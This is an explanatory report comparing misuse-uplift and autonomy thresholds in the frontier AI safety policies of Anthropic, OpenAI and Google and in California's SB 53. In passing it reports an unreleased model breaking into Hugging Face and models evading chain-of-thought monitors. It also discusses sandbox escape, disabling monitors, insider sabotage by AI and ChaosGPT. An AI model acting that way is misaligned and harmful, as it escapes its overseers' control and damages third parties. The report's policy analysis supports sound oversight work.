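# How frontier AI risk thresholds weigh misuse uplift against autonomy

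## What the two kinds of threshold measure

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since September 2023, they have been publishing policies on how they will handle the most severe risks from their models. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research organisation METR. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the policy requires or advises the developer to add safeguards.

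Misuse thresholds measure how much a model helps a person who wants to build a weapon or attack a computer network, while autonomy thresholds measure what a model can do by itself over a long task. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks in much the same way, placing weapons and cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of human control under malfunctions.

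### The if-then rule

Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gives the general rule that if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. His example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer with such a model may release it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain a copy. A developer that can't meet these conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

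Thresholds appeal partly because people can accept the same rule even if they disagree about when, or whether, a dangerous capability will arrive. The rule requires safeguards once the capability arrives and little more than some testing until then.

In practice, tests rarely show clearly that the "if" condition has been met. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. That is weaker evidence than a demonstration that the models could provide such help. Karnofsky recommends leaving a buffer of this sort, so that safeguards start when tests place a model near the threshold. Some findings are firmer. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the top level, "Critical", for cybersecurity, and that stronger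 safeguards would follow.

The "then" also varies in how binding it is. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), pairs each threshold with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. The definition above uses "obliges or advises" to cover both cases.

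A threshold concerns what a model could do, even if it usually doesn't do it. A model that refuses every dangerous request can still cross a threshold, because someone may find a way around the refusals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore commits the company to testing versions of its models that almost never refuse on safety grounds. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on a model's capability, since outsiders may later find better ways to draw it out.

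### Misuse uplift

Misuse uplift is the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from using a model, compared with not having it:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the baseline tools)

Both probabilities depend on who the person is, what they are trying to do, and what tools they would have had anyway, so an uplift threshold must specify an actor, a task and a baseline. It must also state how big a difference counts. OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry specifies all four. The actor is a novice with a basic technical background, the task is creating a known biological or chemical threat, the baseline is the tools available in 2021, and the assistance must be "meaningful".

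Whether a model crosses a misuse threshold can depend on who is assumed to be using it. A specialist may already know what a novice needs explained, and advice on the specialist's hardest problem may be useless to a novice who can't carry out the earlier steps. Anthropic's table of thresholds has one row for people with something like an undergraduate science degree and another for well-funded teams that include recent PhDs.

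Uplift is measured against a counterfactual baseline, meaning the tools a person is assumed to have without the model. OpenAI fixes this baseline at 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example. Amazon's policy, excerpted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sets no date and uses other publicly available research and tools as the comparison. An undated baseline can rise as new models are released. If each new model is counted among the tools a would-be attacker already has, the next model's uplift may always be small, even as the attacker's actual chance of success keeps rising. A fixed baseline avoids that problem but becomes less realistic every year.

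The size of the uplift is the vaguest part of a misuse threshold. Policies mostly use adjectives such as "significant" or "material", and it isn't obvious whether these refer to a relative or an absolute increase. Suppose one model raises a person's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, and another raises it from 40% to 60%. The first increase is tenfold but less than one percentage point, while the second is twenty percentage points but only 1.5-fold. Which is worse in expected harm depends on how many people are in each position, so it can't be determined from uplift alone.

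The ideal measurement would be a controlled trial. Karnofsky imagines one in which determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise try to make a weapon using basic equipment and the model, while a comparison group has everything except the model. Nobody can run that trial, because a successful participant would have made a weapon. Researchers can instead set harmless laboratory tasks that pose similar difficulties, or have a human expert stand in for a future model to see where the help matters most. Most commonly, they ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. Failing these questions is decent evidence that a model is below the threshold, but passing them doesn't show that it is above.

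### Three meanings of autonomy

Autonomy is a model's ability to carry out long sequences of actions towards a goal without human direction. In debates about thresholds, the word covers long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and adaptation, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracked these three abilities together as "Model Autonomy" until it split the category in 2025.

Long unsupervised work is the most ordinary of the three. Testers usually measure it by task horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. A model with an eight-hour horizon might therefore finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes. The same model will have a longer horizon if the tester requires a 50% success rate than if the tester requires 80%. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces a passage in which Microsoft sets one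 of its autonomy levels this way, at general tasks worth multiple days of human labour.

Autonomous replication and adaptation is a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and keep running without human help. To do this, a model needs access to its own weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Magic, a company that develops coding models, defines its threshold as a model that could do all this "if given access to its own weights and prompted to do so". The prompting condition matters because a model can be able to spread without being inclined to, and a criminal might instruct it to.

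Automated AI research means AI doing the work of AI researchers and engineers to a degree that could speed up AI progress. Anthropic counts its threshold as met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate for reasons that plausibly include automation. Even if a developer kept such a model under perfect control, new capabilities, including the ones in the misuse thresholds, could arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them.

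This last meaning is an odd fit for the category of autonomy. A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. This is an uplift threshold, with an actor, a baseline, a task and a size of effect, except that the people receiving the help work at OpenAI and mean no harm.

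None of the three abilities implies misalignment, which is a model pursuing aims or taking actions that its developer and user did not intend. An agent could work alone for a month and do exactly what its user wanted. The worry is a model that has these abilities and is also misaligned. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out the argument that misaligned systems might seek power, and one of its premises is that some systems will pursue goals consistently over long periods. People who find that argument convincing have a reason to watch for long-horizon ability in particular, since a system that can't follow a plan for more than a few hours would struggle to take control of anything.

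### The poisoner and the unwatched agent

Single-response uplift is misuse uplift delivered in an answer that a human then acts on, with the model taking no action itself. Suppose a man who wants to poison people asks a chatbot how, and it answers. The answer raises his chances of success, but he still has to obtain what he needs, do the work, and avoid both accidents and the police.

Suppose a company gives a large task on Friday evening to an agent, an AI system that operates software and takes actions by itself, and nobody checks on it until Tuesday. Nobody involved intends any harm. If something is damaged over the weekend, the agent's own actions will have caused it, perhaps fifty hours after the last human instruction.

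*The AI Agent Index* (2025) draws the same contrast in general terms: chatbots often cause harm through people who act on their outputs, while agents can cause it directly. Unwatched agents already exist. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work for hours, days or even weeks. OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had not caught, paused access, and restored it in limited form with closer monitoring. It argued more generally that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

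Misuse and autonomy can also occur together. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes ChaosGPT, an open-source project from the month after GPT-4's release, whose maker turned the model into an agent and instructed it to destroy humanity. The agent pursued its maker's malicious goal by researching nuclear weapons and posting some tweets, but it failed because it could not plan over a long period.

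The poisoner's chatbot supports an objection to treating autonomy as the main test of danger. It has no goals or plans of its own and may keep no record of the conversation, yet a capable enough model could help a malicious enough user cause a catastrophe. The man already has the long-term goal, so we can't infer that a system is unable to contribute to a catastrophe just because it has no long-term goals. This is true even if the system is obedient, since the man is relying on its obedience. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) cites similar arguments that far more capable AI would still create severe risks of misuse by humans even if it reliably followed human goals.

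The objection seems to me-free logic alone to establish less than its supporters may want.

The objection that a chatbot could help a poisoner shows only that catastrophe does not require an autonomous AI. It does not establish how likely the poisoner is to succeed, and every step still depends on what he can do. It also does not undermine the case for autonomy thresholds, because one can accept that the chatbot is dangerous and still worry about an agent that acts unsupervised.

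"Single response" is also an idealisation, because real help usually spans many exchanges. The person tries something, it fails, and they come back with a question about the failure. Karnofsky's example is a model that can "interactively advise", and one test he suggests is whether a model can diagnose the problem from a photo of a participant's unfinished project. This differs from autonomy because the person, not the model, acts between messages, however many there are.

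### Three families of safeguard

Safeguards against malicious users restrict the help people can get from a model. OpenAI lists training the model to refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals), monitoring use so that staff can catch and ban offenders, and limiting the strongest capabilities to trusted customers.

Refusal training and monitoring fail if someone steals the weights. As Karnofsky points out, anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training, and the developer can't monitor a model running on someone else's machines. Safeguards against theft are mostly conventional security measures, such as strict limits on staff access, separated networks, encryption, and outside audits.

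Safeguards against a model's own misaligned actions have to work even when no user has asked for anything dangerous, so the model may never have a request to refuse. A developer can try to train better behaviour, have monitors review what an agent does, require human approval for some actions, or withhold internet access and credentials. It can also argue that the model is too weak to do serious damage alone. Anthropic expects early safety arguments to rely heavily on this claim. The claim becomes harder to support as models get better at acting autonomously, and a developer then needs a fuller safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

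### What "weight" means

A policy can give one kind of threshold more weight than the other in five ways, and they needn't point in the same direction.

A policy can include one kind of threshold and leave out the other. Meta's policy, in the version that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers, has thresholds for cyber, chemical and biological threats but none for autonomy itself. A policy can also set one threshold to trigger earlier. For example, AI would reach a threshold for assisting every researcher well before it reached one for replacing them all.

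Misuse thresholds may trigger stricter requirements than autonomy thresholds. OpenAI requires security controls and safeguards against misuse for a model rated "High" in biology, but only security controls for one rated "High" in self-improvement.

Duties that apply before release tend to cover autonomy more than misuse, because an agent inside the company can already act, while a chatbot that no outsider can reach can't advise an outside poisoner. Anthropic's regular risk reports cover unreleased models only if those models pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal models in some cases, for risks from circumventing oversight. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, went further and called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning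 run continues. A critic could cite the strictness of OpenAI's duties to argue that it neglects autonomy, or their timing to argue that it neglects misuse.

The remaining sense is testing effort. OpenAI distinguishes automated evaluations, which take less effort, from "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies and outside experts. Testing a threshold with only automated evaluations may miss what a deep dive would find. Some capabilities don't even have a settled test. OpenAI keeps long-range autonomy and self-replication in a separate research list, without High or Critical levels, because it considers its accounts of how they would lead to severe harm not yet mature enough.

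## How developers set the two kinds of threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have misuse and autonomy thresholds in force, but the companies differ considerably in what they must do when a model reaches one. Many of the differences concern the period before release, when a company may already be using the model internally.

### The documents in force

Anthropic revised its policy five times between February and July 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the company has since said that the framework needs rewriting.

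OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026. By then its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and most of the text dated from 2023. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the pressure had grown because Astra had shown early signs of reaching the Critical level for cybersecurity and another unreleased model had caused a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI still used the old levels in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, which describes the tests and safeguards for its newest models.

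OpenAI also wrote a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements. When that document came out in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, so the Preparedness levels are the ones to compare with Anthropic's and Google's.

### The thresholds side by side

In the table below, "ASL-3 protections" are a package of Anthropic safeguards that includes classifiers (automated filters that block dangerous exchanges), special access for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security controls. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models every three to six months. Google uses "critical" for levels at which a model could pose a severe risk, and "tracked" for lower levels at which the risk is significant but not severe. It grades security on a scale from the research organisation RAND, on which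 higher numbers mean protection against more capable thieves.

| Threshold | Actor helped | Baseline | Trigger | Duty | Does it bind before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | People with basic technical training | None stated | Significant help in making and using weapons that could cause catastrophe | ASL-3 protections or stronger | Timing not stated |
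| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons | Well-funded team | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Model can stand in for a world-leading specialist | ASL-3 or stronger across more uses; advice to policymakers | Timing not stated |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | None | None | Sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier becomes plausible | Account of abilities, tendencies, monitoring and risk in Risk Reports | Yes, if an internal model adds significantly to the risk |
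| Anthropic: automated research | Anthropic itself | Fastest sustained progress without much AI help | Model can replace all research staff, or progress doubles in speed | Security projects, logging of AI development, alignment tests, Risk Reports with outside review | Yes |
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, High | Novices | Tools of 2021 | Meaningful help in creating known threats | Security controls and misuse safeguards | Security only |
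| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, Critical | Experts, or nobody | None specific | Help with a highly dangerous novel threat, or completion of the whole process without people | Halt development until Critical safeguards exist on paper | Yes |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, High | Attackers | None specific | Removal of bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks | Security controls, misuse safeguards, misalignment safeguards | Security, plus misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use |
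| OpenAI: cybersecurity, Critical | Attackers, or nobody | None specific | Advanced attacks without human guidance | Halt, as for biology | Yes |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, High | OpenAI's researchers | The same researchers in 2024 | Equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer for each | Security controls | Yes |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, Critical | Nobody | Pace of progress in 2024 | Superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the speed | Halt, as for biology | Yes |
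| Google: CBRN uplift, tracked and critical | Actors with low to medium resources | World without generative AI | Material risk of significant harm (tracked); extra expected harm at severe scale (critical) | Misuse safeguards; security, at level 2+ for critical | Security only |
| Google: cyber uplift, critical | Attackers | World without generative AI | Extra expected harm at severe scale | Misuse safeguards; security level 2+ | Security only |
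| Google: harmful manipulation, critical | Anyone misusing the model | World without generative AI | Large, systematic changes to people's beliefs and behaviour, with severe expected harm | Misuse safeguards; security level 2+ | Security only |
| Google: stealth and situational awareness, tracked | None | None | Google cannot rule out that the model significantly undermines human control | Periodic risk assessment, safeguards if needed, adequate security | Yes, for high-risk internal use |
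| Google: research acceleration, critical | AI developers | Historical rates of progress | Use of the model has substantially sped up AI progress | Safeguards; security level 3 | Yes, for high-risk internal use |
| Google: research automation, critical | Nobody | Human teams at similar cost | Model can do all the work of any Google team improving AI | Safeguards; security level 4 | Yes, for high-risk internal use |

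Anthropic lists no threshold for cyberattacks, while OpenAI has two levels and Google has one. OpenAI's Critical levels for biology and cybersecurity are also hard to classify as either misuse or autonomy thresholds. The biology level, for example, covers both models that give an expert very good advice and models that can run the laboratory equipment themselves, without a human weapon-maker.

### Fixed baselines that move later

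For all its misuse levels, Google compares the model with a world without generative AI. This baseline is demanding because everything older chatbots could already do counts towards the new model's uplift. OpenAI's 2021 baseline for novices works much the same way.

Both companies take rival models into account only later, when they decide how strong the safeguards must be. Google may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers guard them. If a rival model with the same dangerous ability has weaker safeguards, Google's release adds less risk, and Google may accept a higher chance of misuse. OpenAI allows a similar adjustment on stricter terms. It must rigorously confirm that another developer has released such a model without comparable safeguards, judge that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more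 protective than the other developer.

So a fixed baseline protects a model's risk rating but doesn't fully protect the safeguards attached to it. Those safeguards can weaken in response to one competitor after another, even while the model keeps its dangerous rating for years.

Google's list of things to consider includes rival models for misuse but not for research and misalignment. In their place it has the model's own tendencies, and any past incidents. The list isn't meant to be complete, but the difference makes sense. A poisoner who can't use Google's model may simply go to another one, whereas a misaligned agent inside Google is dangerous to Google whatever other companies have released. (Google does let itself match other companies' security against theft for both kinds.)

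### How fast is too fast?

The automated research thresholds come closest to having numbers in them. Anthropic's doubling test refers to progress in AI capabilities, and not to the productivity of researchers. Its worked example supposes that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, which makes a ninefold gain. Double speed means fitting two such years into one:

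9 × 9 = 81

The gain in that year would therefore be 81-fold, not 18-fold. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires a larger speedup. It applies if a leap comparable to the one between o1 and o3, two of its earlier reasoning models, takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and if that pace lasts for several months. If both companies used the same baseline, a sustained tripling of speed would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's speed test. The Critical level would then apply only if OpenAI had a superhuman research agent, which is its other test for that level.

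The companies' other tests are based on whether AI could replace staff. Under Anthropic's test, the AI can cost up to five times as much as the staff it replaces. Google's test covers any team working on AI capabilities, and the AI must cost roughly the same as the team.

A model reaches Google's acceleration level once people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially, so the trigger is partly the event that Google wants to prepare for. OpenAI calls its own fivefold test a lagging indicator. Weapons thresholds don't have this problem, because a company can rate a model as dangerous before anyone has tried to build a weapon with it. Google does set "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to give itself warning, and Anthropic counts a doubling that it expects as well as one that it observes. Even so, a company that waits for a measured acceleration may have very little time left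 to act.

### Google's line between inside and outside

Suppose Google trains a model that reaches its critical levels for both CBRN uplift and research acceleration, and decides not to release it. Google must still secure the weights adequately. It requires safeguards against CBRN misuse only for external deployment, so this model doesn't need them. Before any high-risk internal use, however, Google must judge, with a safety case as support, that its safeguards have reduced the danger from the model's research ability to an acceptable level. It may continue developing the model without either set of deployment safeguards.

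Google's stated reason is that different deployments can lead to severe harm in the two cases. This reason does not cover a poisoner who works at Google and so doesn't have to wait for a release. Google says background checks and access restrictions are enough to address that risk at the present thresholds.

Anthropic takes the threat from insiders more seriously, at least for models that can automate research. Its industry recommendations for these models include controls that even a company's chief executive and most privileged engineers would find hard to bypass. The concern extends beyond a single disgruntled employee, because whoever controls automated research might also control much else.

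Google's testing schedule also doesn't match its rule. Google commits to a full assessment of critical capabilities before a new model's first external release. It runs its wider risk process throughout development, but only "as appropriate". The release date is therefore the clearest deadline for testing, although duties under the research thresholds can start well before then.

Google's stealth level covers models that are aware enough of their surroundings, and good enough at getting around basic oversight, that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control. Although that sounds at least as grave as anything in the misuse section, Google classes it as a tracked level, which requires no safety case, and treats it as the point where misalignment risk may begin. Google can also accept the risk without proving its safeguards effective if it judges that the model is very unlikely to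 have dangerous tendencies. The misuse thresholds have no such exception, because the harmful intent in misuse comes from a human.

The order reverses for security, where Google recommends level 2+ for all its critical misuse thresholds, level 3 for research acceleration and level 4 for research automation. It reasons that the people who would gain most from CBRN help are unlikely to be able to steal a model, while anyone who stole a model that can automate research could use it to reach every other dangerous capability. It adds that level 4 would do little good unless the whole industry adopted it.

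### What OpenAI attaches to a High rating

OpenAI attaches lighter requirements to a High rating in self-improvement than to one in biology. Taken alone, this difference suggests that OpenAI considers AI that speeds up AI research less dangerous than AI that coaches a novice.

OpenAI explains that the High level for self-improvement is a milestone. Reaching it suggests that acceleration may be starting, and that OpenAI should by then have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at the Critical level. The High level for biology describes a danger that would exist on the day of release. Because the self-improvement level is further from disaster, comparing the two levels' requirements line by line somewhat exaggerates the neglect of autonomy.

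The difference remains, though. In OpenAI's main table, only the High level for cybersecurity requires safeguards against misalignment, and it requires them for large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI worries that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy could break out of its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) or disable its monitors, after which the company could no longer track any other risk. A model that does much of OpenAI's research would also have many opportunities to interfere with safety work, but a High self-improvement rating alone doesn't trigger the same rule. OpenAI partly addresses this gap in its separate list of research topics, where it proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for models rated High or Critical in any category.

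OpenAI has now had to apply both ratings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's decision that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released externally to reach High for self-improvement. OpenAI said it had strengthened its internal defences against misuse and against unauthorised actions by misaligned models, which was more than its own table required. Mowshowitz credited the company with rating the model openly and taking extra precautions, but did not expect the precautions to be enough if they were ever really needed.

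At the Critical level, OpenAI's written duty is the same in all three of its categories. It must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, when it had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI paused only part of its work. Axios reports that it suspended about two weeks of the reinforcement learning that prepares models for deployment, held back its largest planned training run, and kept many Astra and cyber workloads on hold until they met a tougher security standard. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with a Critical cyber rating and stronger safeguards.

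### Duties that begin during training

OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. This is the company's most concrete new duty, and it does not depend on a High or Critical rating. Classifiers sample the model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, and OpenAI aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. The monitoring increases computing use by about 20%. OpenAI had already been using the system since 7 August whenever Astra used tools.

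The trigger here is general ability, so no finding about weapons or research is needed. There is a good practical case for this, because a duty that starts only after a particular test result gives no protection when the company misjudges the model. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring every model above a certain general level is cruder and more expensive, but fewer things have to go right for the monitoring to be running when it is needed.

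OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides the company's safeguards by stage. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research, tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely during internal use, and protects against both misuse and misalignment once a model is public. This practice is close to Google's written rule, since both companies guard against misalignment from early on and against misuse mainly at release.

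OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers autonomy in more detail than the Preparedness levels, with three tiers for loss of control. Tier 2 describes a model that is about as effective as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when monitors read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Tier 3 describes a model that outperforms the best experts, works alone for extended periods, and evades detection so well that monitoring can't rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts on self-improvement, and has no fixed list of safeguards for each. It promises more generally not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Models may soon reach Tier 2. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some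 tests, though Tier 2 requires a model to evade detection reliably.

### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its competitors do, but it does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if competitors don't. It separated the plans from the recommendations in February 2026 because of a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the most capable models.

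The separation affects the two kinds of threshold differently. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep specific safeguards at least as strong as they are now. For misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, it mainly plans to describe in Risk Reports what its models can do, how they tend to behave, how it monitors them, and how much risk remains. The matching industry recommendation is much stronger and calls for a convincing argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

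This duty to publish looks weaker than a duty to prevent harm because it is easier to meet, but it has the advantage of covering models the public has never seen. Risk Reports must cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater misalignment or research risks than earlier ones, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. An internal model that had only become better at helping people make weapons would not trigger either requirement.

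Anthropic's plan is much more extensive at the automated research threshold. The company intends to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees and models. It will also test Claude's alignment systematically, try unconventional ideas for protecting the weights against the world's best-resourced attackers, and build an internal team that is better at finding jailbreaks than outside bug bounty participants. Anthropic recommends that the industry go further, with security that would probably match RAND's level 4.

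Anthropic's remaining promises to delay also depend on this threshold, and it makes no equivalent promise for the weapons thresholds. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will hold back development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control. If competitors do have such models but all of them can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. These conditions are narrow. Neither would be met in a close race against even one careless competitor, which is probably when a delay would be hardest to choose voluntarily.

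Anthropic and Google have disagreed about why automated research is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic explained that the threat at a lower research threshold it then used was mostly sabotage by AI inside the company, which generally did not depend on anyone stealing the model's weights. Google's security levels are instead based on the concern that a thief could use the model to catch up with or overtake everyone else. Anthropic's current recommendations include defences against both sabotage and theft. The difference affects spending, because securing the weights does little to prevent sabotage by a model already in use inside the company.

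### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and a Chinese laboratory

Autonomy thresholds are common but not universal among other large developers, and their scope varies. Meta had none when METR compiled *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in December 2025, while Microsoft had one for advanced autonomy that included AI research. Amazon's February 2025 framework has thresholds for automated AI research, CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, but none for general autonomy.

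xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took another route in its risk management framework of August 2025. It covered loss of control by setting a limit on dishonesty: a model had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. This measures what a model tends to do and not what it is able to do, so it isn't a capability threshold in the usual sense. A limit of one lie in two is also very generous for a system that people might leave unsupervised.

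In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework includes loss of control among its main risks, alongside cyberattacks, biological threats and large-scale persuasion. These documents all date from 2025, and their publishers may have revised them since.

### Scoring the three main frameworks

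On the five senses of "weight", none of the three main frameworks favours the same kind of threshold throughout.

Anthropic covers the two kinds of threshold equally, with two rows on weapons and two on what AI does by itself. OpenAI covers misuse more, since its main table leaves out general autonomy and self-replication. Google covers misuse slightly more, with misuse levels in three domains compared with three levels for stealth and research.

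OpenAI's latest ratings are the best evidence about which kind of threshold triggers earlier. GPT-6.2 Sol is rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology, but below High for self-improvement. Misuse safeguards therefore apply to a model that hasn't reached even the High threshold for self-improvement, so misuse triggers earlier at OpenAI. The Critical cyber level is partly about autonomy, which weakens this evidence a little. Anthropic leans towards triggering earlier on autonomy, because its misalignment row applies as soon as serious sabotage is plausible, a lower bar than significant help with a weapon. Google is split, because its stealth level applies when it cannot rule out a danger, while its acceleration level applies only after the acceleration has happened.

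Whether developers are stricter about misuse or autonomy depends on how high the threshold is. OpenAI is stricter about misuse at High and equally strict about both at Critical. Anthropic promises more definite safeguards for known weapons than for misaligned AI, but reserves its most demanding plans and its promises to delay for automated research. Google is stricter about autonomy, since it recommends the tightest security for its research thresholds and otherwise follows similar procedures for both.

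Before release, Google and Anthropic both clearly give more weight to autonomy than to misuse uplift. OpenAI's written levels give the two nearly equal weight, with security controls for all three categories and misalignment safeguards for one. In practice, though, the monitoring OpenAI added in August shifts the balance towards autonomy.

Testing effort is the hardest to score because companies don't publish what they spend on each threshold. The GPT-6.2 card has separate sections of tests for the High and Critical levels in biology, but for self-improvement it has only a section on High, the level that Astra has just reached. This suggests that OpenAI puts more effort into testing for misuse, although counting sections is a poor way to measure effort. Google assumes that attackers may try harder than its own testers to draw out dangerous knowledge, so it tests conservatively for that. It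 doesn't expect anyone to try harder than Google to automate AI research, so there it may rely partly on its own experience of how much AI is speeding up the work. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its research threshold as it then stood, but said that confidently ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was getting harder and took more subjective assessment than it would like. Despite concluding that the model was below the threshold, Anthropic published a report on its potential for sabotage.

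## How laws and government evaluators treat uplift and autonomy

Most developers' safety frameworks are voluntary, but Bengio and colleagues report that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the frameworks' practices into legal requirements. California, New York and the European Union have gone furthest. The rules in all three cover both help with weapons and loss of control, but they let developers decide how capable a model must be before extra safeguards apply.

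### California's single harm floor

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The central term is "catastrophic risk". In the text that the policy database AGORA reproduces as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

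- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The weapons clause covers misuse uplift, and the other two cover autonomy. But the clause on unsupervised conduct doesn't require misalignment. It would apply to an agent that stole on its owner's instructions without supervision, as well as to one that began stealing without being told to.

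Cyberattacks appear only in the clause on unsupervised conduct. If a criminal gets advice from a chatbot and then carries out the attack himself, none of the three clauses seems to apply, even if the attack does billions of dollars in damage. So for cyberattacks, the definition covers autonomy but not single-response uplift. The definition doesn't mention automated AI research. A doubling in the speed of AI progress wouldn't injure anyone in a single incident, so under this definition it matters only through what the resulting models do.

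Using one harm floor for all three clauses is a choice about weight, since fifty-one deaths then count the same whether a terrorist caused them with a model's advice or an agent caused them alone. That seems fair to the victims, but the floor sets a minimum only for the harm per success, while expected harm also depends on the number of attempts and the chance of success. The definition also makes no distinctions above the minimum. A model that could help someone start a pandemic and an agent that could steal $1.1 billion both pose a "catastrophic risk", although the pandemic might kill millions.

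People who think one kind of disaster has much worse extreme outcomes than the other will therefore object to using the same floor for both. Someone worried about permanent loss of control might also object that an escape counts only if it could lead to the same 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, when a harmless escape may be the best warning anyone gets. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the law counts property damage from a "single incident", while estimates of cybercrime usually add up a year's losses. An agent that carried out a million small thefts could do enormous damage without clearly meeting the definition.

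The death threshold was originally higher, at more than 100 deaths, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators also folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk", which shifted the law's focus from what a model can do to the harm that might follow.

### A baseline for answers but not for agents

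SB 53 writes a counterfactual baseline into law by excluding risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). Because other AI models don't count as public sources, a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives it too. Unlike OpenAI's baseline, which is fixed at a date, this one rises as people publish more.

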